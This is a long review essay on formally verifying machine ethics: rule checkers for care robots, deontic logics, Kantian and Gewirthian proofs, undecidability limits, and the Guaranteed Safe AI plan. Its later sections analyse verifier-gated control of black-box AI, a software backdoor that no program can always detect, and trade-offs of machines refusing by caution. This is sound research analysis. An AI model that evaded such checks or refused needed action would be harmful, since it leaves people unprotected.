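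The model checker can also compare the rules with a model of the robot itself. In an example from Calinescu and colleagues, engineers accidentally design ALMI to put its current task ahead of an emergency. The checker returns a counterexample in which the user falls while ALMI is fetching ingredients, and ALMI doesn't call for help until five minutes later.

The checks for insufficiency and over-restrictiveness, like the smart home's scenario checks, cover only cases that somebody has already thought of. For example, the solver finds the problem with the unconscious user only if helping her is listed among the robot's purposes.

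### Nine systems and 233 rules

Feng and colleagues tested the tool on nine systems, including ALMI, a dressing robot, a system for protecting forests and a driverless car that gives way to emergency vehicles. An ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher, a psychologist, a safety analyst and three engineers wrote 233 rules in small teams. Each team reviewed its rules by hand and agreed on them before anyone ran the tool. The tool took less than a minute per system.

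The tool found 20 conflicts, 8 redundancies, 2 cases of over-restrictiveness and 38 genuine cases of insufficiency. (These add up to 68, though the paper's abstract gives a total of 62.) It also reported 6 concerns that the teams dismissed as spurious. Some of these decisions took discussion. For instance, the tool could show that the rules let patients disconnect the sensors that monitored their health, but one team had to decide whether that was bad.

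More than half of the defects were omissions, and every system had at least one. The teams' most common repair was adding a rule, at 60% of their changes. These results fit the earlier evidence that people who approve formal rules often miss what those rules permit. They also suggest that a tool that checks only for contradictions would miss most of the defects in a set of moral rules.

The evaluation does not show how many defects the tool missed, because nobody had an independent list to check its results against. The people who wrote the rules also co-wrote the paper, although they worked separately from those who built the tool. There is some reason for caution, because the tool reported no over-restrictiveness in ALMI's 39 rules in 2024, yet Calinescu and colleagues later used the unconscious user as their example of that defect. The rules may have changed in between, or perhaps nobody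 had listed the relevant purpose.

*LEGOS-SLEEC* (Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues, 2025) describes what eight people found difficult about an early version of the tool. The group included a doctor and, as in the other study, produced 233 rules, so the two studies presumably overlap, but this paper reports only 40 defects. The participants complained that the tool did not point out simple errors such as misspelled names, so they had to guess what was wrong. Its explanations of conflicts also listed every sensor reading at every moment, when only a few mattered.

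The researchers improved the tool and had a philosopher, a software engineer, a psychologist and a doctor try both versions. Each person used the old version on some systems and the new one on others, and two of the four started with the new version. All four worked faster with the new version, on average taking about 40% less time to resolve a conflict and about half as long to deal with an omission. The sample was very small, and some of the gain came from autocomplete. The researchers measured speed, not the quality of the repairs, so a participant who settled the fall-and-fire conflict quickly by weakening the user's refusal would have counted as a success.

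### Enforcing the rules while the robot runs

De Sanctis and colleagues' robot helps patients with diabetes follow a diet and an exercise programme. They built a separate program, an enforcer, to make the robot follow its nine rules. The enforcer monitors the robot's sensors, determines which rules apply and overrides the robot's planned tasks when necessary.

This design has a practical advantage over proving properties of the robot's own software, because the enforcer does not depend on how the robot makes its plans. It could therefore supervise a robot that had learned its behaviour from data. Staff can also change the rules without reprogramming the robot, for instance to suit a different patient.

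In 750 tests with randomly chosen conditions, the enforcer always gave the instruction that the researchers expected. By the rule of 3, this supports an error rate of at most about 0.4% under those conditions. The average delay was 76 milliseconds and the longest was 104, too short for someone waiting for a meal to notice. The researchers then made up 110 larger sets of rules, with up to 1,200 clauses. Doubling the number of clauses roughly quadrupled the evaluation time, but real sets are small enough that this doesn't matter yet.

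Checking rules in advance can be much harder than running them, because the check has to cover every possible situation rather than only the present one. Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024) proved in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* that deciding whether a set of such rules implies a given obligation is coNP-complete. In the worst case, every known method takes time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

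The researchers derived the expected answers in the 750 tests from the rules themselves, so the tests could not reveal a bad rule. One rule for training sessions shows why this matters. When the patient is not exercising, the robot shows her the next exercise after a minute's rest. There are three exceptions, in this order:

1. If she did fewer repetitions than expected, the robot encourages her.
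2. If it has already encouraged her, it asks how she wants to continue.
3. If the exercises have caused her a physical problem, it suspends the session and alerts a nurse.

De Sanctis and colleagues use Troquard and colleagues' translation of "unless", in which an exception counts only if all the earlier ones hold too. If $C_0$ means that the patient is not exercising and $C_1$, $C_2$ and $C_3$ are the conditions of the three exceptions, the robot alerts the nurse only when

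$$C_0 \wedge C_1 \wedge C_2 \wedge C_3$$

is true. Suppose a patient completes every repetition but hurts her knee. Then $C_1$ is false, and the rule tells the robot to show her the next exercise. A test of this case would count that as correct.

The researchers chose the order deliberately, so that the robot would not interrupt a session just because a patient lacked motivation. They say the robot's ordinary program, rather than its ethical rules, should deal with severe physical problems. But in ALMI's language, as Calinescu and colleagues describe it, the outermost exception takes precedence, so under the same rule the robot would alert the nurse about the injured knee. The curtain rule does not reveal this difference, because under both readings the robot opens the curtains for a user who is dressed and distressed. A nurse or lawyer who approved the training rule in English could not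 know which reading the robot used.

De Sanctis and colleagues wrote the rules themselves and revised them after interviewing the four experts, all academics in computing fields who had published on SLEEC rules. That is a much narrower group than the method calls for. The enforcer also depends on the rules being complete, because it treats any situation where no rule applies as ethically acceptable.

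The 750 tests used simulated sensor readings. The researchers also showed the training rule working on a real humanoid robot, but that prototype did not yet implement time limits, so it could not have enforced ALMI's emergency rules. Those rules differ from a plain instruction to call for help mainly because they limit how long the robot may wait.

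## Moral theories checked by theorem provers

The care robot's designers wrote rules for one robot and its user. Other researchers start from a general moral theory, such as Immanuel Kant's, write it as axioms and use a theorem prover to work out what follows. They need a logic that can handle ordinary reasoning about duties, but the standard one fails on a simple example about a man and his neighbours.

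### Jones and his neighbours

In standard deontic logic, $O\,p$ means "it ought to be that $p$". $O\,p$ is true if $p$ holds in every ideal world, meaning every possible situation where people do all they should. The logic assumes that there is always at least one ideal world.

In 1963 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm described a case that this logic cannot represent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Bit More on Chisholm's Paradox* gives it as four statements, where $g$ means Jones goes to help his neighbours and $t$ means he tells them he is coming.

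| Statement | Usual translation |
|---|---|
| Jones ought to go | $O\,g$ |
| It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them | $O(g \rightarrow t)$ |
| If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them | $\neg g \rightarrow O\,\neg t$ |
| He doesn't go | $\neg g$ |

All four statements could easily be true together. But Jones goes in every ideal world, and in every ideal world he tells the neighbours if he goes, so the first two statements imply $O\,t$. The last two imply $O\,\neg t$. *Models of the Chisholm set* (2016) explains that Jones would then have to both tell and not tell the neighbours in every ideal world, so there can be no ideal world. This contradicts the logic's assumption that there is at least one. Since anything follows from a contradiction, a prover given these four statements could derive any obligation, including one to burn down the neighbours' house.

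Another translation of the third statement, $O(\neg g \rightarrow \neg t)$, avoids the contradiction but makes the statement empty. An "if–then" in this logic is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. Jones goes in every ideal world, so any "if–then" that starts with his not going is true there, including "if he doesn't go, he tells them". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox*, the translations in general either contradict each other or lose another property they should have, such as independence.

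The puzzle matters for machines because any machine that can fail needs rules for what to do after it fails. For example, the rule "If you have missed the deadline for calling an ambulance, call at once" has the same form as Chisholm's third statement.

### What ought to happen, given what has happened

The usual remedy is a conditional obligation, $O(A \mid B)$, read as "$A$ is obligatory given $B$". One way to define it is to rank situations from best to worst and require $A$ to be true in the best ones where $B$ is true. Suppose it is best for Jones to go and tell, second best to stay and say nothing, and worse to do anything else. Then he ought to go, he ought to tell given that he goes, and he ought not to tell given that he stays. The two duties about telling no longer conflict because they apply to different situations.

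This doesn't settle what Jones ought to do, all things considered. Loewer and Belzer observe in *Dyadic Deontic Detachment* that philosophers have proposed two quite different conditional operators, each of which captures only part of what "ought" means. A logic by José Carmo and Andrew Jones therefore has separate operators for ideal obligations, which depend on everything that could have happened, and actual obligations, which depend on what is still possible.

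In *Faithful Semantical Embedding of a Dyadic Deontic Logic in HOL*, Benzmüller, Farjami and Parent (2018) translated Carmo and Jones's logic into higher-order logic, a very general language that proof assistants such as Isabelle/HOL already support. This made the logic usable on a computer without a new prover. Each statement becomes a property of worlds, and $O(A \mid B)$ becomes a relation between two sets of worlds that obeys five conditions. They proved that a formula is valid in the original logic exactly when its translation is valid in higher-order logic. *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (2019) extends the technique to a family of deontic logics.

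In *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics*, Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler (2019) use a prover for a simpler logic, temporarily replacing each statement about beliefs or duties with a plain symbol. They warn that treating such statements as ordinary predicates is faster but quickly leads to inconsistencies.

A faithful translation also preserves any faults in the original logic. Benzmüller and colleagues call Carmo and Jones's logic immune to Chisholm's paradox, and it does avoid the contradiction. But two of the five conditions bring back a conflict between duties. One condition lets a duty carry over to a narrower range of situations if Jones can still fulfil it there. The other lets a duty carry over to a wider range in a weaker form: fulfil it, or be in one of the added situations. The first two statements imply that Jones ought to go and tell, and the argument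 then runs as follows:

1. If the only possibilities are "go and tell" and "stay and tell", he ought to go and tell.
2. If "stay and say nothing" is also possible, he ought either to go and tell or to stay and say nothing.
3. If "go and tell" is no longer possible, he ought to stay and say nothing.

Swapping the two ways of staying at home gives an equally good proof that Jones ought to stay and tell. The logic allows conflicting duties, so a prover would not derive every statement from them, but Jones gets no guidance. The ranking avoids this because, under it, the third step holds only if saying nothing is better than telling.

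### Gewirth's argument for rights

Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019), in *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*, used an extended version of this logic to check an argument by the philosopher Alan Gewirth. Gewirth wanted to derive morality from what it means to act, so that no agent could reject it without self-contradiction. According to his Principle of Generic Consistency, every agent must accept that it has rights to freedom and well-being and that all other agents have the same rights. In outline, the argument is:

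1. I act voluntarily for some purpose.
2. I regard that purpose as good.
3. I need freedom and well-being to achieve any purpose at all.
4. So my freedom and well-being are necessary goods for me.
5. So I have a right to them, which means that other people ought not to interfere.
6. The same reasoning applies to every agent, so every agent has this right.

The argument depends on who "I" refers to, so Fuenmayor and Benzmüller borrowed a notion of validity from the philosopher David Kaplan. A sentence is valid in this sense if it is true whenever anyone says it. "I am here now" is valid, for example, even though the speaker could have been somewhere else.

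Fuenmayor and Benzmüller found that Gewirth's argument relied on premises he had not stated. They added three to get from step 4 to step 5:

- If an agent necessarily regards something as good, and it is possible, then it ought to happen.
- If something ought to happen, it ought to be possible. (Kant's better-known principle is that if something ought to happen, it *is* possible.)
- Someone is interfering with a state of affairs exactly when that state of affairs is impossible.

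These premises imply that my freedom and well-being ought to exist, so they ought to be possible, and so nobody ought to interfere with them. A laptop can check the whole proof in under a second.

Critics of Gewirth have long doubted the move from "I need this" to "you ought to let me have it". In the formal version, that move depends on the first added premise, which starts from what one agent values but uses an "ought" that is not limited to that agent. A selfish agent could agree that it has reason to protect its own freedom and still reject the premise. The third premise is also odd, because it implies that if a disease makes someone's well-being impossible, somebody must be interfering with that person's well-being.

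Fuenmayor and Benzmüller showed that the axioms of Gewirth's theory are consistent, though they do not defend the theory. Nitpick, a program that searches for small models and counterexamples, found a model of the axioms with two worlds and one individual, and one model is enough to rule out a contradiction.

Kornai proposed using Gewirth's principle as a safeguard for advanced AI, arguing that a rational machine could not violate human rights without contradicting itself. The formal proof supports this only for a machine that accepts all the premises, including the three that Gewirth left out.

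### Kant's test in Isabelle

*Automated Kantian Ethics* (Singh, 2022) added Kant's categorical imperative to Carmo and Jones's logic. Singh used the Formula of Universal Law, the version that allows people to act only on a maxim they could will everyone to follow. A maxim is a personal principle of action, which Singh represents as circumstances $C$, an act $A$ and a goal $G$, as in "when short of cash, falsely promise to repay a loan, to get some easy money".

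Singh follows the philosopher Christine Korsgaard's view that a bad maxim would defeat itself if everyone adopted it. If everyone short of cash made false promises, lenders would stop lending, and the promises would no longer bring in money. In the formal version, a person wills a maxim if she does $A$ whenever $C$ holds. The maxim is effective if $G$ comes about exactly when she wills it. A maxim that would be ineffective if everyone willed it is prohibited.

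Singh used Nitpick to show that this prohibition does not already follow from the underlying logic, so she added it as an axiom. Nitpick then found a model of the enlarged theory, which shows that the theory is consistent. Singh had already found that the axiom leads to a contradiction unless it excludes badly formed maxims, such as "when I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast in order to eat breakfast".

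Singh wrote eight tests to compare the encoding with what philosophers expect of Kant's theory. For example, obligations should apply to everyone equally and should never contradict each other. The system should also be able to prohibit both false promises, which depend on a social convention, and murder, which remains possible no matter how many people commit it. Singh's version passed all eight tests, an earlier formalisation by Moshe Kroy passed two, and the underlying logic alone passed none. However, Singh used the tests to guide development, so they were not an independent check. None of them required the system to permit a harmless act.

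Singh then tried the system on a famous objection to Kant. A murderer comes to the door and asks whether his intended victim is at home. Murderers would stop believing the answers if everyone lied to them, so the lie would fail and Kant's rule would seem to forbid it. Korsgaard replies that the murderer hides his intentions and assumes that you don't know them, so he would still believe you. Isabelle proved that the lie is permissible. But according to a note in the published proof, Isabelle did not use the common-sense assumptions Singh had supplied, including those about what the murderer would believe.

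The proof that ordinary lying is wrong has a more serious problem. Singh's text describes a maxim as well formed if its circumstances do not already contain the act or the goal. The printed definition is much stricter:

$$\forall w\,\big(\neg(C \rightarrow G) \wedge \neg(C \rightarrow A)\big)$$

Both "if–then" statements must be false in every world, so the definition covers only maxims whose circumstances hold in every world, whose act the person never performs and whose goal never comes about. It is never true that everyone wills such a maxim, so the condition "if everyone willed it, it would be ineffective" holds automatically, and the axiom prohibits the maxim whatever it is about.

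Isabelle's record of the proof supports this reading, because it shows that the proof uses neither the definition of a lie nor the assumption that people stop believing a statement if everyone lies about it. The same steps would therefore also prove that joking is prohibited. Singh also reports a proof that joking is permissible, but if "permissible" means "not prohibited", both can be proved only if the assumptions about jokes contradict each other.

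Singh presumably meant that the circumstances do not *guarantee* the act or the goal, which requires a counterexample in at least one world, not in every world. To find out which results still hold, someone would have to correct the definition and rerun the proofs.

### A version based on causes

*Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (Olson, 2026) presents the Formula of the Universal Law Logic, another logic for the same test. Olson omits circumstances from maxims because people can tailor the circumstances. Singh gives the example "When my name is John Doe, I will lie to get some easy money", which could pass the test because so few people would act on it.

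Olson's logic has explicit rules for causing and willing. Under these rules, nobody wills both something and its opposite, and anyone who wills something also wills whatever follows from it. Anyone who acts for a purpose must regard the act as a cause of that purpose. To test a maxim, the program assumes that an agent acts on it in a world where everyone does the same, and searches for a contradiction.

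In Olson's main example, Karli wants to make a false promise to Jan to get money for travel.

1. Someone else also wants travel money, so in the imagined world that person makes a false promise too.
2. People believe promises to repay only if nobody makes false ones, so nobody believes them.
3. A promise brings in money only if people believe it, so Karli's promise would not get her the money.
4. But Karli is acting on her maxim, so she must will that her promise does get her the money.

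The last two steps contradict each other, so the maxim is impermissible. Unlike Singh's proof about lying, this one depends on the facts about trust. Olson's logic can also separate strict duties from looser ones. Karli's contradiction concerns whether her act would achieve its purpose, and it produces a strict duty never to make such promises. A maxim of never helping anyone leads to a different contradiction, because people need help to stay alive and only the living can will anything. This produces a looser duty to help some people sometimes.

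Olson wrote these proofs by hand and does not report checking them with a theorem prover. The background facts also need revision. Under the second, a single false promise anywhere destroys everyone's belief in promises. Adding the obvious fact that someone has made a false promise would make even an honest promise to repay a loan impermissible, because the promise could no longer bring in money. Olson acknowledges that promising survives occasional abuse and suggests adding terms such as "most" and "few" to the logic.

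The resulting duty to help is also strange. Karli's original maxim was to help nobody in order to have leisure time, and the formal result is that she must help somebody *in order to have leisure time*. Kant would hardly consider leisure the right reason to help. Olson's rule also treats a maxim as impermissible unless the program can prove it permissible. This requires showing that no contradiction follows, which no program can do in every case.

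Both systems depend on how someone describes the action. Olson notes that if Karli murdered Jan and described the act as destroying a collection of cells, the maxim might pass the formal test. Choosing the right description probably takes moral judgment, which the test was partly meant to replace.

### Consistency and truth

Someone who rejects the conclusion of a checked proof must either reject an axiom or show that the encoding misrepresents the theory. The proof provides no reason to accept the axioms.

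A model gives even less support to a theory, because it shows only that the axioms do not contradict each other. A theory that forbids every lie and one that permits lies that save lives could each have a model, but they cannot both be true. An inconsistency is more decisive, because at least one axiom must then be false. Even so, the repair may be small, as when Singh excluded badly formed maxims.

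Formalisation can still advance a moral dispute. Gewirth's critics can now challenge a particular premise, and his defenders can try to replace it and rerun the proof. A proof assistant can also list the facts that each step used, which can expose faults that ordinary prose could hide for years. For example, a reader can tell from this list that Singh's proof about lying does not depend on any facts about lying.

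### Obligations for a court and a bank

*Deontic Temporal Logic for Formal Verification of AI Ethics* (Priya and Rao, 2025) applies standard deontic logic with added temporal operators to data about existing systems instead of a philosopher's argument. Priya and Rao wrote five requirements for COMPAS, the risk-scoring program for defendants, and five for a loan-approval system, then used an automated solver to check them against public datasets. COMPAS failed three of its requirements and the loan system failed two, so Priya and Rao classed both as unethical.

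The next table shows the five failed requirements, with each predicate replaced by the data Priya and Rao used for it. $P$ means "it is permitted that", and "labelled" means that COMPAS gave the defendant a risk score of at least 5 out of 10.

| System | Requirement in English | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Assess people without using sensitive attributes | $O(\text{not African-American} \rightarrow \text{reoffended})$ |
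| COMPAS | Never label people because of sensitive attributes | $\neg P(\text{African-American} \rightarrow \text{labelled})$ |
| COMPAS | Never label people who have no prior offences | $\neg P(\text{no prior offences} \rightarrow \text{labelled})$ |
| Loans | Treat financially similar applicants alike | $O(\text{similar} \rightarrow \text{same decision})$ |
| Loans | Never base decisions on sensitive attributes | $\neg P(\text{female} \rightarrow \text{approved})$ |

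Most of these formulas do not match the English. The first requires every defendant who is not African-American to have reoffended, which has nothing to do with how COMPAS reached its scores.

The last formula goes wrong in the same way as Chisholm's puzzle, by putting an ordinary "if–then" inside a statement about duty. Forbidding something means requiring its opposite, and the opposite of "if female, then approved" is "female and not approved". The formula therefore requires every applicant to be a woman whom the bank turns down, so any dataset that includes a man or a successful applicant would fail. By the same reasoning, the second formula requires every defendant to be African-American and unlabelled. A dataset's result on these tests is therefore no evidence of discrimination if it fails or of fairness if it passes.

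The requirement about similar applicants is sensible. The loan system failed it because applicants with similar incomes and credit scores received different decisions. Priya and Rao interpret this as a gender disparity, but the formula does not include gender, and the applicants may have differed in other ways, such as existing debts. The system passed a requirement that rejected applicants be able to appeal, but the code counts every rejected applicant as able to appeal.

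Two of the general axioms also together imply that a bank could make a biased system fair by attaching an explanation tool to it. Any system that relies on an external tool to explain its decisions is ethical under one axiom, and every ethical system is fair under the other.

Priya and Rao present their results as illustrations of a method, not as findings about the deployed systems, and stress that they examined recorded decisions rather than the models themselves. This limits what even a corrected formula could show. Their definition of counterfactual fairness requires a decision to stay the same when only a sensitive attribute changes. Testing COMPAS for that would require running it twice on the same defendant with only the recorded race changed, and a table of past scores does not contain the second run.

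## A moral choice that no program can always make

Most of the faults described so far can be fixed by correcting the formula or adding the missing rule, then running the check again. In *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014) constructed a case that has no such fix. A robot must choose between two options, one of which is clearly better, and it has all the facts that determine which. Yet no program can choose correctly in every version of the case.

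### The engineer in the switch tower

The case is the last of four variations on the runaway trolley. In the first, the trolley will hit either children or workers, so neither option is good. In the next two, a guard can stop a villain at the railway switch only by shooting her. In one, she is about to change her mind, and in the other, the switch has rusted and won't move. Both versions have a better option, but the guard lacks the information to recognise it.

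In the fourth case, the villain returns as an engineer, apparently reformed, to install software that will control the switch. The software may be sound, or it may have a hidden trigger, such as a certain sequence of signals, that sends a train onto a track where people are working. She hands over the complete source code, which determines whether there is a trigger, and promises that the program always responds quickly. A robot must detain her if any input would set off the trigger and release her if none would.

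### The halting problem

The robot's difficulty comes from a result that Alan Turing proved in 1936. Some programs finish and others run forever, and the halting problem is to determine which will happen for any given program and input. Running the program answers the question only if it finishes, because a program that has been running for a year might still finish a minute later.

Turing showed that no algorithm can solve the problem in every case. Suppose one did, and call it $H$. A programmer could then use $H$ to build another program, $D$, which takes the code of any program $P$ as its input:

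1. $D$ uses $H$ to find out whether $P$ would halt when given its own code.
2. If the answer is yes, $D$ goes into an endless loop.
3. If the answer is no, $D$ halts.

$D$ can be given its own code as input. If it then halts, $H$ must have answered no, and if it runs forever, $H$ must have answered yes. Both answers are wrong, so $H$ cannot exist.

To connect this to the switch tower, Englert and colleagues turn every halting question into a question about railway software. Take any program $B$ with an input $y$. The engineer writes a controller, $A$, that responds to a signal of $n$ bits by running $B$ on $y$ for $n$ steps and then stopping. If $B$ has finished by then, $A$ sends the train towards the workers. Otherwise it sends the train down the safe track. Then

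$$A \text{ endangers the workers on some signal} \iff B \text{ halts on } y$$

If $B$ takes a million steps to finish, for example, $A$ behaves perfectly on every signal shorter than a million bits. The engineer has also kept her promise, because $A$ always responds in time proportional to the signal's length. A robot that could always tell whether to detain her could therefore solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

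The robot could try every signal in turn, starting with the shortest. It would eventually catch any guilty engineer, but it would never finish checking an innocent one and might hold her forever. If it stopped checking after a week, it would have to release some guilty engineers or go on holding some innocent ones.

The moral question here is easy, but the robot cannot always answer the question about software. A robot that released a guilty engineer after a careful search might also be excused, because its mistaken belief would have been reasonable. Englert and colleagues do not say whether a human guard would do better.

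They use the result to support a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, but also worry that governments could use it to excuse a machine's war crime as a "*provably* unavoidable exception". That would be a bad excuse, because the theorem only rules out a single procedure that is right about all programs. It does not imply that any particular killing was unavoidable, or that anyone had to put the weapon in a position to kill.

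### Rice's theorem and what it leaves open

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice published a much more general result about properties that depend only on a program's behaviour, meaning the outputs it gives for each input. According to Rice's theorem, if some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

"Never acts wrongly" is a property of this kind if someone has defined which outputs are wrong in response to which inputs. Nobody can decide it in general because, for any $B$ and $y$ as before, a care robot could run $B$ on $y$ in the background and hit its patient if $B$ finishes. The robot acts wrongly if and only if $B$ halts on $y$. The argument works for Kantian, utilitarian and Asimovian definitions of "wrongly", as long as some programs comply and others don't.

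But engineers usually need to judge only the program they are about to install, and the theorem does not prevent that, as the proofs about the aircraft and the humanoid robot show. They can also restrict what they build, for example to programs without open-ended loops, which always halt.

Limits on the input help too. If the railway switch accepts signals of at most 20 bits, there are only 2,097,151 possible signals, and a computer could test the engineer's software on all of them. Even the halting problem can be solved in principle for a machine with finite memory, because a machine that returns to an earlier state without any new input will repeat itself forever. This may not help in practice because of state explosion. Just one kilobyte of memory has $2^{8192}$ possible states, a number with 2,467 digits.

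A checker can also avoid mistakes by sometimes answering "don't know", but Turing's proof implies that it will then miss some correct answers. Suppose $H$ is never wrong but may run forever without answering, in which case $D$ runs forever too. Either answer about $D$ running on its own code would be wrong, so $H$ never answers, and $D$ never halts. Anyone who trusts $H$ can work out that $D$ never halts, but $H$ cannot give that answer. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, prove a related conflict between never making a false claim, being trusted never to do so, and always matching human ability. Their definitions are strict, and a machine that failed to match human ability only on puzzles like $D$ could still be very useful.

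Finally, the theorem does not apply to safeguards outside the program. The robot in the switch tower could padlock the switch in the safe position while people are working on the other track, and release the engineer. Her software's output would then not affect the workers. The rehabilitation robot's enforcer is the same kind of safeguard.

*The Verification Gap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites Rice's theorem among several results that it presents as undermining the promise of safe and controllable AI. But a developer can keep that promise without a method for checking all programs. *Why Machines Can't Be Moral* (2024) argues that a moral agent must be able to reach a fresh decision in every situation, in time to act on it. It argues that, because of the halting problem, nobody can be certain that a machine with learned ethics will always do so, and concludes that such machines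 cannot be full moral agents. But the lack of a general test does not show that every such machine would sometimes fail to decide in time. A timer could force a decision, but the paper does not count falling back on an earlier plan as acting morally. People often run out of time and fall back on earlier plans, so this standard would probably exclude them too.

### Answers that take too long

Even when a procedure can always answer a question, it may take too long to be practical. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) examines how the amount of work grows with the size of the problem for machines that follow different moral theories. Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as $n^2$. If the work grows exponentially or faster, a slightly larger problem can take centuries longer.

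Suppose a consequentialist care robot finds a patient on the floor. It has $n$ possible actions, such as calling a nurse, checking for injuries or helping her up, and it can look up the moral value of any plan instantly. If it may perform only one action, it compares $n$ values. If it may combine actions, it has to consider each combination separately, because two drugs that are safe individually may be dangerous together. That gives $2^n - 1$ plans. Order can matter as well, since it is better to check for injuries *before* moving her. The number of plans is then

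$$\sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{n!}{(n-k)!}$$

which for four actions is $4 + 12 + 24 + 24 = 64$. The last column of the table gives the time needed to compare all the ordered plans at a billion per second.

| Possible actions | Plans, ignoring order | Plans, counting order | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 | 64 | Under a millionth of a second |
| 10 | 1,023 | 9,864,100 | A hundredth of a second |
| 15 | 32,767 | 3.6 trillion | 1 hour |
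| 20 | 1,048,575 | 6.6 billion billion | 210 years |

A real robot would also have to predict the results of each plan. One common method uses a Bayesian network, a graph of how events affect each other's probabilities. Calculating exact probabilities in such networks is NP-hard, so computer scientists expect no method to be fast in every case. Approximating them is also NP-hard in general. If the robot can observe only part of its surroundings and has to plan for an unlimited future, finding the best policy is undecidable.

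A rule like "never lie" takes little work to apply, but somebody has to choose and justify it. Kant's universal-law test, for instance, may require a model of people who are themselves predicting each other. Stenseke therefore rejects the general claim that duty-based ethics is computationally simpler than the alternatives. Reynolds's *On the Computational Complexity of Action Evaluations* (2005), an earlier and more limited comparison, found duty-based and consequence-based evaluation equally complex, and only hedonism simpler.

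Machines can also learn from examples, an approach Stenseke associates with virtue ethics. A standard formula gives a number of labelled examples that is enough for a learner to be reliably accurate:

$$N = \frac{1}{\epsilon}\left(\ln |\mathcal{H}| + \ln \frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the acceptable error rate, $\delta$ is the acceptable chance of exceeding it, and $|\mathcal{H}|$ is the number of rules the learner considers. Suppose a machine classifies acts as courageous or not from ten yes-or-no features, and any rule based on those features could be the right one. With $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ both at 5%, about 14,000 examples are enough. With twenty features, the machine needs about 14.5 million. Assuming that the right rule is simple greatly reduces these numbers, but then the designers have to justify that assumption.

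Stenseke concludes that "perfect moral machines are impossible", but the results concern optimal answers in the worst case. The aircraft that Dennis and colleagues studied had only a handful of emergency plans to compare. Leading utilitarians, including Bentham and Mill, treated their principle as a standard for judging actions, not as a calculation to perform before each one. A machine could therefore choose a good enough option, although someone would have to decide how much worse than the best option it may be.

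These limits apply to testers as well. If nobody can compute the best of the robot's 6.6 billion billion plans, testers cannot confirm that the robot chose it. A tester could show that a plan was not the best by finding a better one, but failing to find one would prove little.

### Building machines for proof

Englert and colleagues recommend requiring makers of intelligent machines to supply a specification, the software and a computer-checkable proof that the software meets the specification. In the switch tower, the engineer would have to supply the proof, and the robot would release her only if it was valid. Checking a proof is a routine task that always finishes. She might have to simplify her software to make a proof possible. Steve Omohundro similarly writes, in a comment on Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), that engineers must design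 systems so that their safety "*can be formally verified*".

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out a general plan for doing this with powerful AI systems. The plan has three parts, each of which can be weaker or stronger.

| Part | Purpose | A weak version | A strong version |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | Predicts the effects of the system's outputs | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | Models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited |
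| Safety specification | Defines which effects are acceptable | Rules in ordinary language, interpreted by another AI system | Formal rules for a comprehensive set of safety properties |
| Verifier | Establishes how reliably the system meets the specification in the world model | Improvised tests | A proof, or a sound upper limit on the probability of failure |

The AI system can remain a black box. It proposes an action or a design, and the proposal goes ahead only if the verifier can show that it meets the specification. This avoids the obstacle in Rice's theorem, because the verifier can reject any proposal it cannot decide. Undecidability then leads the verifier to reject some useful proposals, but it does not make the system less safe. Engineers would also monitor the system in use and switch to a simpler backup controller if events departed from the world model.

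Dalrymple and colleagues accept that the world model may be wrong. If the chance of an error is at most $\epsilon$ at each step, a system proved safe over $n$ steps will be safe in reality with probability at least

$$(1-\epsilon)^n$$

Suppose a care robot makes one decision per second and $\epsilon$ is one in a thousand. The guarantee is about 94% for a minute but less than 3% for an hour. The robot may do much better, since not every modelling error leads to harm. A 99% guarantee for a whole day would require $\epsilon$ to be about one in 8.6 million. The proof would still depend on statistical evidence for that figure, and collecting it would take about 26 million correct predictions in a row, or ten months of continuous operation, even if errors were independent.

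### Describing harm and the world

Dickson renews Fetzer's objection that a proof cannot guarantee what happens in the physical world. His example is the Perseverance rover, whose engineers used formal verification to rule out certain bugs in its landing software but proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all missions to Mars have failed, and one analysis attributes about a fifth of the risk to software. By those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from 50% to 40%.

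Living things are even harder to model. Dalrymple and colleagues propose machines that refuse to synthesise dangerous DNA. Dickson replies that predicting what a new virus will do to someone would require simulating the whole body, which has about 36 trillion cells. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. In a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that the three-part plan only moves the problem, because its supporters still have to show that the world model matches reality.

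Nora Ammann, a co-author of the proposal, answers these critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). She argues that a model can be accurate without being exact. To show that a machine won't overheat, engineers need an upper limit on its temperature, not a prediction to the nearest degree. Similarly, a checker could compare each of a virus's proteins with the proteins on the surface of human cells. If none of them could let the virus into a cell, the virus could not infect anyone. The checker would also reject some useful gene therapies, but it would not need to simulate a human body.

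This is a good answer to the claim that safety proofs need a perfect simulation, but it covers only one route to harm. Dickson also mentions DNA inserted directly into human cells by gene editing, which a test for viral entry would not detect.

Caution of this kind also works best when refusing is safe. If a DNA synthesiser rejects a harmless order, a researcher loses some time. The smart home's refusal to evacuate was also cautious, in a sense, but its residents would have burned. A care robot that touched people only with their explicit consent would never grab someone against her will, but it would also fail to catch her if she fell. Dalrymple and colleagues recognise part of this problem in noting that nobody can safely shut down a self-driving car's controller on the road. Their solution is a trustworthy backup, but in a moral emergency the backup would also have to choose the right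 action.

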